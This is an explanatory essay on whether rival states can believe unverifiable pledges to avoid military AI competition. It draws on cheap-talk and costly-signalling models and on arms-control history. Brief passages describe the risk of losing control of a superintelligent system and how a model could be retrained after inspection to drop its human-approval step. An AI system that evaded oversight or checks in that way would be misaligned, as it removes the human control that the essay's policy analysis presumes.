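# Whether Rival Powers Can Credit Unverifiable Pledges to Stay Out of a Military AI Race

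## What is promised, and why is it hard to check?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces, in anything from software that sorts satellite images to drones that find their own targets. For about ten years, diplomatic talks on military AI were mostly about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that the discussion has widened since 2023 to include decision-support systems, which help officers choose targets, plan operations and analyse intelligence. Many governments worry that competition in these technologies will become an arms race, in which each side builds mainly because it expects the other to.

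Some states and companies make non-participation pledges, which are public promises to stay out of some or all military AI development, supply or use. Rivals usually cannot verify these pledges, that is, check them using evidence that does not depend on the pledger's own word. They still have to decide whether to credit a pledge, which can mean either raising their estimate that the pledger is keeping it or changing their own plans because of it. A defence ministry may well raise its estimate but leave its plans unchanged if being wrong would mean losing a war.

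### What pledgers promise

The loosest promise is not to race. At a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the head of China's delegation, Li Chijiang, said that China would "refrain from engaging in an AI arms race with other countries". In the English version of the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the same sentence commits China to "advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. The two commitments are compatible because racing and modernising differ more in motive and pace than in hardware. This also makes it hard to say what China would have to do to break the promise.

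Britain has promised something narrower. In its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the government writes that it possesses no fully autonomous weapons and "has no intention of developing them". It adds that no state "should develop or deploy such systems." The difference between developing and deploying matters to a rival, because a state that promises only not to deploy a weapon may still design, test and store it, and could then field it early in a crisis. An intention is also weaker than a promise, since a later government can form a new one without anybody having lied.

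Companies can promise not to supply weapons. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including the Chinese firm Unitree, published an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots and adding that "we will not support others to do so". The pledge covers the companies' own conduct but does not stop a buyer from adding a gun afterwards.

Other pledges allow military AI and promise only that a person will stay in charge of it. Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", as TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reported. Jiang was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI.

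Nearly all of these are partial pledges, which rule out certain military uses while other military work continues. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems* records that Luke Pollard, as Britain's Minister for the Armed Forces, told Parliament the country was looking "to use more artificial intelligence enabled weapons systems in the future". His statement is consistent with the British pledge, which covers only fully autonomous weapons. A foreign government that mistook the pledge for a promise to avoid all military AI might later accuse Britain of a breach that never happened.

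### Pledges, treaties and neutrality

A treaty binds its parties under international law, and a breach gives the others legal grounds to respond. A pledge is a political statement that the pledger can withdraw on its own. In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, China's disarmament ambassador said that if the United States doubts China's commitment never to use nuclear weapons first, the nuclear powers can negotiate a legally binding instrument. That would answer only part of the doubt, because legal form makes the consequences of a detected breach more serious but doesn't help anyone detect one.

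A treaty doesn't need inspectors if the weapon is easy to see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which limited large warships without providing for inspection. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. The treaties restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

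For military AI, governments have mostly produced political texts. RSIS (2026) reported that by late February 2026 the outcome document of the A Coruña summit had 40 endorsements, none from China or the United States, while its predecessor had more than 60. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva had been running for more than a decade when a group of delegations declared, in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), that the working draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument.

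Legal neutrality, by contrast, is the status of a state that stays out of a war between others. It chiefly obliges the state not to give either side military help. It does not require disarmament, and Switzerland and Sweden kept substantial armies through the Second World War. A neutral state could therefore build autonomous weapons without breaching its neutrality, while a member of a military alliance could sincerely promise never to build any. The 1907 Hague convention on neutrality in land war also does not require a neutral government to stop its companies from exporting arms to a belligerent. A company's promise not to supply would fill that gap.

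### False trust and false distrust

A rival that cannot check a pledge may believe one that the other side is breaking (false trust) or disbelieve one that the other side is keeping (false distrust). Whether a rival believed a pledge is therefore a separate question from whether it was true, and a government's disbelief is no evidence that the other side lied.

The United States came close to making both mistakes with Iraq, one after the other. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the 1991 Gulf War, and hid most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The outside world learned of the hidden work only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 American analysts knew Iraq was skilled at concealment, so they no longer counted a lack of direct evidence in its favour. They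 concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that it was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The analysts were therefore wrong about what Iraq had, but less clearly wrong about what it would have done later.

A state that wrongly trusts a pledge is left unprepared for a weapon it thought nobody was building. Wrongly distrusting a pledge wastes money on an unnecessary response, and in Iraq it contributed to a war. It also takes away an honest state's reason to abstain, since that state accepts a military disadvantage and gets no restraint in return. Defence planners tend to guard against misplaced trust first. Britain's strategic defence review, which members of Parliament quoted in the exchange with Pollard, starts from the assumption that the country's competitors "are unlikely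 to adhere to common ethical standards" in autonomous weapons.

### The dispute over human control

Some disagreements about a pledge are not errors, because the two sides never agreed on what its words meant. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone into a ten-kilometre square for half an hour, set to attack any air-defence radar it detects without anyone approving the individual strikes. The drone is an autonomous weapon by the common description that Palayer and Bruun give.

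French policy would permit it. France's (2024) submission to the same UN report proposes banning "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, meaning those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. An annex that France wrote with six other European states explains that such a weapon could set its own objectives, or change its programme or mission without any human validation. Weapons that identify and engage targets by themselves, within a framework that a commander has set, count as "partially" autonomous and would be regulated instead. Generals would probably not want a fully autonomous weapon as France defines it, so France would give up little by banning them.

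Britain, by contrast, defines a weapon as fully autonomous if it operates without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. The right kind of involvement varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the purpose, so the British armed forces would themselves judge whether their involvement was enough to keep the radar-hunting drone outside the definition. An older British definition, since withdrawn, covered only machines that could understand higher-level intent, which let the ministry forswear such weapons without giving up anything it could then build. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a parliamentary committee that interested parties define autonomy in ways that reflect their perceived interests. The British and French definitions fit that description, although technical disagreement alone could explain some of the variation.

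Washington and Beijing also use different terms. American policy speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment", while much of the UN debate uses "meaningful human control". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that explaining one phrase in terms of the other still leaves room for differing interpretations and for scepticism between the two powers. Brookings (2020) observed that Chinese military writers discuss "AI weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". A 2011 dictionary of the Chinese armed forces defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition emphasises the weapon's intelligence and leaves open who gave the order. When American and Chinese experts began an unofficial dialogue in 2019, they found that they needed two parallel lists of definitions, one from each side, to understand each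 other. The American list is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who took part in that dialogue, wrote in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026 that without a shared definition of meaningful human control, both countries could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Even perfect inspection would not solve this problem, because two governments could agree on every fact in the record of a drone strike and still disagree about whether a human had been in control. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the proposals in the Brookings piece when Reuters covered them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published by The Straits Times.

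### Why an inspector would learn so little

Even if the two sides agreed on a definition, an inspector would first have to find something recognisably military. A model that summarises insurance claims can also summarise intercepted radio traffic, and one that counts cars in aerial photographs can learn to count tanks. Developers train civilian and military versions on the same kinds of chips with the same methods, so an inspector can't tell from the building or the training run who the customer will be.

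Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit many of them. To explain which ones, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can distinguish the military version of 24 weapon technologies from the civilian one, and how widely each technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look harder when the two versions are difficult to tell apart, and if the technology is widely used, they will also see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement.

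Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology sits in a few isolated facilities, and states have accepted inspections there because they reveal little about the rest of the armed forces. Drones, cyber weapons and space systems have the same ambiguity and are also widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found that arms control had failed for almost every technology in it.

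In their conclusion, they predict from their theory that military AI will also fall in the dead zone, with any sign of its purpose hidden in source code. This prediction concerns agreements to limit a capability. They suggest that states might do better to agree on behaviour, whose effects others can observe, though others would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

Another difficulty is that a clean inspection result applies only to the copy inspected, on the day of the inspection. A missile that inspectors have counted and destroyed is gone, but the owner of a model can copy the file to another site before the visit and restore it afterwards. The owner can also retrain the model, or change only the instructions that surround it, so that a system that waited for approval during the inspection stops waiting a week later.

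Nuclear inspectors working under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this case to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to read a model's purposes from its internal workings, but their methods have not produced evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A state's promise is therefore limited by what it knows about its contractors, and a company's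 by what it knows about its customers.

Even people who watch a drone strike may be unable to tell whether a pilot or the drone's software chose the target. Both kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and they leave similar wreckage. The difference is in a software setting and perhaps a log file, which is kept by the country that made the pledge. Armed forces can also have human operators approve every strike during an exercise that foreigners are watching, then remove that step in wartime, when jamming cuts the radio link or targets appear faster than people can judge them.

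### Proof can expose secrets

A state that intends to keep its pledge could try to prove it by opening everything to inspectors, including its code, logs, contracts and control rooms. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom do this because of what else the inspectors would see. They note that arming is expensive, and that two rivals could often reach the same balance more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why rivals fail to agree, because a state can always make cheating visible by letting inspectors in.

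Their model has a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost *k* to try for a new weapon, and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival notices the attempt with probability *τ*. An agreement saves both sides the costs of arming or fighting, and *S* stands for the value it saves, which is also the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the weapon would be worth to the first state compared with being caught and punished, and *δ* is the weight that both put on the next period. The first state will keep its word only if

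$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda G.$$

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The condition sets a minimum for *τ*, the transparency requirement. With invented values of *δ* = 0.95, *S* = 2, *G* = 12 and *k* = 0.2, a state whose cheating would have a 10 per cent chance of success in each period stays honest if the rival would notice at least 44 per cent of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent and the other values stay the same, the rival must notice 76 per cent. Technologies that a state can quickly convert to military use need much closer monitoring, and monitoring works worst on those that look civilian. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships.

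The transparency-security trade-off arises because openness raises *τ* but also gives the rival information that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would do better to exploit that information than to honour the agreement, and a state that foresees this will not open so far. This limit is the security requirement. When it is lower than the transparency requirement, no amount of inspection satisfies both sides, and there is no agreement. A one-sided pledge starts from a worse position than the agreements in the model, because the rival has offered nothing in return and so has no reward to withdraw.

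Interwar arms control is a close parallel to AI. The powers that limited battleships also discussed limiting aircraft but gave up, partly because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Only inspection could have distinguished civilian from military production, and Britain refused it. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". An outsider could not have told from the refusal whether Britain was hiding weakness or strength.

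Iraq obstructed inspections for a similar reason. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to the security office that had been responsible for concealing it. Saddam lived in those palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. High-level American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have given inspectors access and the war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motive, but the claim about the war is less secure, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied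 with proof of disarmament.

The trade-off can also ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded with intrusive inspection at only one production plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of permitted missiles. Whether anyone can build an equivalent for software is a question about monitoring methods.

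For now, checking pledges about military AI could expose both military and commercial secrets. An adversary that learns the rules a system uses to pick targets also learns how to build decoys, and the same model may contain a company's most valuable trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to balk at disclosing their algorithms for both reasons. Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, gave a similar explanation for why neither China nor the United States signed the A Coruña declaration: the secrecy of military AI makes rules very hard to verify, and each country fears keeping them while the other cheats. According to Geopolitechs' summary of the article, Jin also gave less flattering reasons for the American refusal, but applied this one to both countries.

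Much of what outsiders can observe is compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute is a measure of capacity, but most pledges concern use. In September 2026, for example, it was unclear which AI models China's armed forces used, according to *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Yet reporters could establish that at least seven university laboratories that support those forces had tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

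| What an outsider can see | What it suggests | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: purchases, and attempts to get round export controls | How much computing a military or its suppliers want | Which models run on the chips, and for whom |
| Data centres: buildings, power supply, cooling | How much capacity a country has to train and run models | How much of that capacity does military work |
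| Procurement notices | What the armed forces are openly asking for | Secret contracts, and what suppliers actually delivered |
| Exercises and parades | Which drones and other weapons units have | Targeting rules, and whether a person must approve each attack in wartime |

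## When should a rival believe a promise it cannot check?

A rival that can count a country's chips but cannot see who uses them has to decide how much to trust the country's word. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true, and most non-participation pledges come close to that. Listeners can still sometimes learn from cheap talk, depending on what the speaker would gain by misleading them.

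### When words carry information

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show when an unverifiable claim is believable using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who doesn't. The employer can offer her a demanding job or an easy one. Suppose an able Sally would be bored in the easy job, and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one. She then has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing by asking.

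Often a speaker wants to mislead the listener only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a speaker can still inform the listener, but only in broad categories, and that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

Suppose a state's military AI effort could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and its rival thinks every level equally likely. The state wants to look unthreatening without looking weak, so it would like the rival to guess 10 points below the truth. An exact figure would be useless, because the state would understate it and the rival would correct for that. But the words "modest" and "large" can be informative if both sides understand the line between them to be 70. The rival guesses 35, the midpoint of 0 to 70, when it hears "modest" and 85 when it hears "large". A state at 75 would like the rival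 to guess 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it admits that its effort is large. If the state wanted the rival to guess 25 points or more below the truth, no dividing line would work and its words would carry no information. This may be one reason why governments' promises about military AI are so vague, though vague promises are also harder to break.

Even when honest talk is possible, the rival can ignore it. If the rival ignores everything the pledger says, the pledger has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the rival then has no reason to start listening. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. They think it absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no motive to lie. It is easier to imagine between governments that have treated each other's statements as propaganda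 for years.

### Why a military race is a hard case

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to what people say about their own plans. A statement is self-signalling if only a speaker who means it would want the listener to believe it. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to follow through once the listener believes it. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests between friends who want to eat together.

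A promise not to build autonomous weapons usually fails the self-signalling test. A state that means to keep the promise wants its rival to believe it, because the rival may then hold back too. But a state that secretly plans to build the weapons also wants to be believed, because a rival that holds back is easier to overtake. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives this kind of situation, where the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth, as a standard case in which talk cannot inform the listener.

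A promise is self-committing if the pledger would want to keep it when the rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. A state in that position would break its promise even if the rival trusted it. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. A pledge to hunt the stag is self-committing because a hunter who expects the other to help would rather hunt the stag than rabbits.

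The pledge still isn't self-signalling. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits therefore gets 8 instead of 7 by persuading the other to hunt the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing even in this game. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talk would help the hunters a good deal. They point out that competition law discourages rival firms from talking about prices because such talk might work, and that experiments generally support this concern.

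They add that an offer of mutual restraint would become self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheat worse off than if nobody had cooperated. This is less reassuring for military AI than for pricing, because firms can usually see what their competitors charge, whereas a state that breaks an uncheckable pledge may never be punished.

### When both sides would rather not race

A promise that cannot be checked has a better chance of being believed if both sides fear the race itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would be a stag hunt. A state that tried to build it first would risk provoking a war, losing control of the system, and handing enormous power to a few people at home, so each state would prefer that nobody tried.

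Shared danger may not be enough. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. Katzke and Futerman also describe a public promise as a relatively weak commitment, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Their argument also does not extend to military AI in general, where they expect arms control to fail. An armed drone can give its owner an advantage without much danger to the owner, and most existing pledges concern weapons of that kind.

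A narrower fear of accidents can also lead rivals to be honest with each other. If two navies both want to keep their uncrewed ships from colliding in crowded waters, each has a reason to tell the other its ships' real routes, since a false route makes a collision more likely.

States may also want to avoid a race because it is expensive, but be unsure whether their rivals feel the same way. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks when two such states can come to trust each other. In his model, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a benign state has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, and a hostile state has those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being benign. Two benign states that trust each other too little will both arm, although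 both would have kept a promise not to. Trust here concerns what a state wants, so a rival could correctly judge a state to be benign and still find it building weapons out of fear. Kydd suggests that benign states make gestures that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show how a very small doubt can grow into an arms race, and how talk might stop it. In their model, almost every state would stay unarmed if it were sure its rival would too, but a few would arm regardless. Suppose those few make up 2 per cent of all possible rivals. States that would arm at a 2 per cent risk of facing an armed rival then arm too. If they make up another 3 per cent, the risk rises to 5 per cent, which leads still more states to arm, and so on. Under some conditions every state ends up arming, however small the first group is.

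If each state first announces that it is a dove or a hawk, Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which peaceful states say "dove", and so do committed armers, who want the other side to stay unarmed. States in between, which mainly want to match the other side, say "hawk". If one side says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "hawk", both hold back, because each has shown that it is not a committed armer. If both say "dove", they usually hold back too, because the states in between have said "hawk", so a peaceful state that hears "dove" is almost certainly dealing with another peaceful one. If committed armers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

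Even then, a sincere dove is sometimes deceived. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. The British knew they could not easily assess Hitler's military strength but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to respect. The model's hopeful result depends on such leaders being rare, and a rival that doubts a pledge about military AI probably doubts that they are. The result is also only one possible equilibrium, since the two sides could always ignore each other's announcements.

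Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a gloomier result by making the states unsure instead about whether military technology favours attack. If it does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise they are in a stag hunt. Each gets a slightly different reading of the technology. Both may correctly conclude that they are in a stag hunt, but each can still doubt whether the other knows that it knows this, and further doubts of the same kind follow. Under the model's assumptions, neither state ever cooperates. Letting one side talk does not help, and under some conditions neither does letting both talk. Military AI may fit this model better than Baliga and Sjöström's, because armed forces do not yet know how far it will favour the attacker.

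### How far a pledge should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a pledge justifies. Write *A* for the pledger abstaining, *C* for it competing in secret, and *M* for it making the pledge. The rival's new estimate is

$$P(A\mid M)=\frac{P(M\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(M\mid A)\,P(A)+P(M\mid C)\,P(C)}.$$

Suppose that before hearing the pledge, the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other state is abstaining. It also thinks that 90 per cent of abstainers would make the pledge, as would 60 per cent of secret competitors. Out of 100 such states, 27 of the 30 abstainers would make the pledge, and so would 42 of the 70 competitors. Only 27 of the 69 pledges would be sincere, so hearing the pledge raises the rival's estimate to 27/69, or about 39 per cent.

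If pledging were perfectly cheap talk and every state wanted its rival to hold back, competitors would pledge as often as abstainers and the estimate would stay at 30 per cent. The gap between 90 and 60 might arise because a secret competitor fears a leak, or because its officials do not want to put their names to a lie. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies situations like this, in which people communicate through several channels and misreporting through some of them has a downside for the sender. Words can also matter between open adversaries. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a threatened state that can respond by building arms or changing its alliances, and finds that an adversary's cheap talk can affect how the state sees the adversary's intentions.

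With the same numbers, a refusal to pledge is more informative than a pledge. Only 3 of the 30 abstainers stay silent, compared with 28 of the 70 competitors, so silence lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that a state will stay out of the race from 30 per cent to about 10. This result depends on abstainers nearly always being willing to pledge. If many refuse for other reasons, such as a dislike of binding themselves, silence is much weaker evidence.

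### When the belief is strong enough to act on

An estimate of 39 per cent does not by itself tell a defence ministry what to do. Let *p* be the rival's estimate that the pledger is abstaining, and suppose the rival must choose between building a weapon and holding back. If the pledger is abstaining, holding back leaves the rival better off by *G*, which includes the money it saves and the dangers it avoids. If the pledger is secretly competing, holding back leaves the rival worse off by *L*, because it is unprepared. On average, holding back is better if

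$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

*L* is the harm from trusting a false pledge and *G* is the harm from distrusting a sincere one. If *L* is four times *G*, the rival should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure the pledge is sincere. In the example, the pledge raised its estimate from 30 to 39 per cent, so it should still build the weapon. To raise the estimate from 30 to 80 per cent, the pledge would have to be one that fewer than one secret competitor in ten was willing to make.

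Acharya and Ramsay derive a threshold of the same form, and the formula also works with payoffs from other models. These payoffs are illustrative, but they show how much the answer depends on the kind of race the states think they are in.

| Payoffs | *L* | *G* | Threshold for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Rabin: stag hunt | 7 | 1 | 87.5% |
| Worked example above | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Yoder and Haynes: two benign states | 1 | 1 | 50% |
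| Katzke and Futerman: superintelligence race | 1 | 8 | 11% |

Katzke and Futerman's table appears to swap the payoffs for a state that races alone and one that holds back alone, so the 11 per cent threshold is based on the argument in their text instead. It is low because they assume mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual race. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control would choose different payoffs and get a much higher threshold.

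Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, argue that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions and must plan for the worst. In the formula, they treat *L* as so much larger than *G* that the threshold is close to 100 per cent. That is reasonable if the loss would be conquest, but less so for a weapon that the rival could copy within a year, because the loss would then be smaller and temporary.

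A small shift can change the decision of a rival near its threshold. If the rival in the example had started at 75 per cent, the same pledge would have raised its estimate to about 82 per cent, above the 80 per cent it needs to hold back. With that threshold, this pledge changes the decision only for rivals whose prior lies between about 73 and 80 per cent.

A rival also has several decisions to make, each requiring its own level of confidence in the pledge. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure adversaries who fear that powerful AI would allow it to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk but think they have some value as evidence. An adversary might start a preventive war only if it were quite sure of the danger, so a modest increase in its confidence in American restraint could be enough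 to prevent the war. Suppose a rival would sabotage the pledger's data centres only if it put the chance that the pledger would stay out of the race below 35 per cent. A pledge that raised its estimate from 30 to 39 per cent would prevent the sabotage, even if the rival kept building its own weapons.

Real people may need more persuading than Kydd's model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for real money in randomly matched pairs. The computer made each player benign or hostile and told them the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Players could not talk, but they could use their choice in the first of two rounds to show good intentions. In Kydd's theory, benign players can always reassure each other if the first-round stakes are right, however little they trust each other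 at the start. But in the experiment, when the chance of a benign partner was one third, 60 to 80 per cent of the pairs in which both players were benign failed to cooperate, even at the middling stakes that should have suited them best. Students playing for about a dollar are a weak guide to how defence ministries behave, but the result suggests that mistaken distrust can persist even when both sides have an honest way to overcome it.

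### What the example leaves out

The 30, 90 and 60 per cent are invented, and no intelligence agency could measure their real equivalents, but the conclusion that the rival should keep building does not depend on the exact figures. If secret competitors made the pledge only 30 per cent of the time, hearing it would raise the rival's estimate to 56 per cent, still well short of 80. If they made it 85 per cent of the time, the pledge would barely raise the estimate, to 31 per cent. Two rivals could also hear the same pledge and put different numbers into the formula, especially if they disagree about whose side the pledger is on.

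The example also allows only two types of pledger. A real state might keep its promise in peacetime and drop it in a crisis, or abstain only as long as it believes its rival is abstaining. If the pledge is partial, the rival must also make a separate estimate for the work it leaves out.

Finally, the example has only one round. A sceptical rival learns very little from hearing the same pledge again, because a government that has lied once can easily repeat the lie. Six independent pieces of evidence as strong as the pledge would lift the rival's estimate from 30 to 83 per cent, which is over the threshold, but repeated pledges are not independent. Intentions can also change between rounds, even without a change of government. Patell and Guest point out that the same people can come to want different things, especially as their country grows more powerful. So even if a rival was right to believe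 a pledge in the year it was made, it could be wrong to rely on it five years later.

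## What can a government or company give up in order to be believed?

In the running example, a pledge that required no sacrifice raised the rival's estimate of the chance that the other state was abstaining by only 9 points, from 30 to 39 per cent, because 60 per cent of secret competitors would have made it too. Suppose the pledge requires a sacrifice that only 10 per cent of secret competitors would accept, while 90 per cent of abstainers still would. Out of 100 states, 27 of the 30 abstainers and 7 of the 70 secret competitors would make it. The rival's estimate rises to 27/34, or about 79 per cent, just short of the 80 per cent it needs before it will hold back.

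A costly signal is an act or commitment that would require a greater sacrifice from a deceiver than from an honest party. That difference matters more than the size of the sacrifice. If a sacrifice deterred half of the abstainers and half of the competitors who would have pledged without it, the estimate would again be 39 per cent. A badly chosen sacrifice can also deter honest states. If only 60 per cent of abstainers would accept the sacrifice that deters most competitors, a pledge raises the estimate to 72 per cent instead of 79, and 12 of the 30 abstainers stay silent and look like competitors.

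The rival also has to see the sacrifice. A defence ministry may give up a great deal by cancelling a secret drone programme, but a rival that never knew of the programme learns nothing from its end. Outsiders can easily see when a company loses military contracts, as Anthropic did after refusing the Pentagon some uses of its models, but they may find it harder to judge how much the loss hurt. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to four AI companies in 2025 with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Turning down that much money would be a far greater sacrifice for a small robot maker than for Google, and a company with no prospect of military customers gives up nothing by promising not to look for any.

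### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal between states, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more by classifying signals by whether the sender bears the cost immediately or later, and whether its later actions affect the final cost. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

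A government ties its hands when it makes a commitment that will hurt it later only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include public policy statements and votes in international bodies. A prime minister who tells parliament that the country will never field drones that choose their own human targets risks a scandal if one appears.

Whether breaking a pledge causes a scandal depends on what exactly the government promised. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human "in the loop", as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and foreign leaders often cite it as if it did. It also doesn't cover software that recommends targets to commanders, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The Pentagon could therefore disappoint a rival on both points without breaking its own rule.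 A law would bind the government more firmly than a directive, because changing a law usually requires the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force, though it bases its case on the operational risks of military AI, not on reassuring rivals.

Somebody also has to be willing to punish a broken pledge. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it. Survey experiments have produced conflicting results on whether voters turn against a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Other countries may be more willing to punish a breach. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, concluded from a survey experiment that the risk of damage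 to a state's reputation abroad can make its commitment to peace more credible.

The pledger pays sunk costs up front and cannot recover them, whatever it does later. CSET gives the example of large investments in AI testing facilities. A government might spend heavily on a test range for checking that military systems stay under human control. The spending would show that it took the subject seriously, but a government secretly competing in the race could also afford the range and could use it to improve its weapons.

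Instalment costs are those the pledger commits itself to pay in the future whatever happens. Quek treats the construction of a US nuclear base in an allied country as a sunk cost and its upkeep as an instalment cost. For AI, CSET suggests long-term verification work and tools that track the chips in data centres. A rival may suspect that a later government will stop paying, and Quek notes that the pledger may also have to tie its hands to make the instalments believable. The rival would at least get a warning if the payments stopped.

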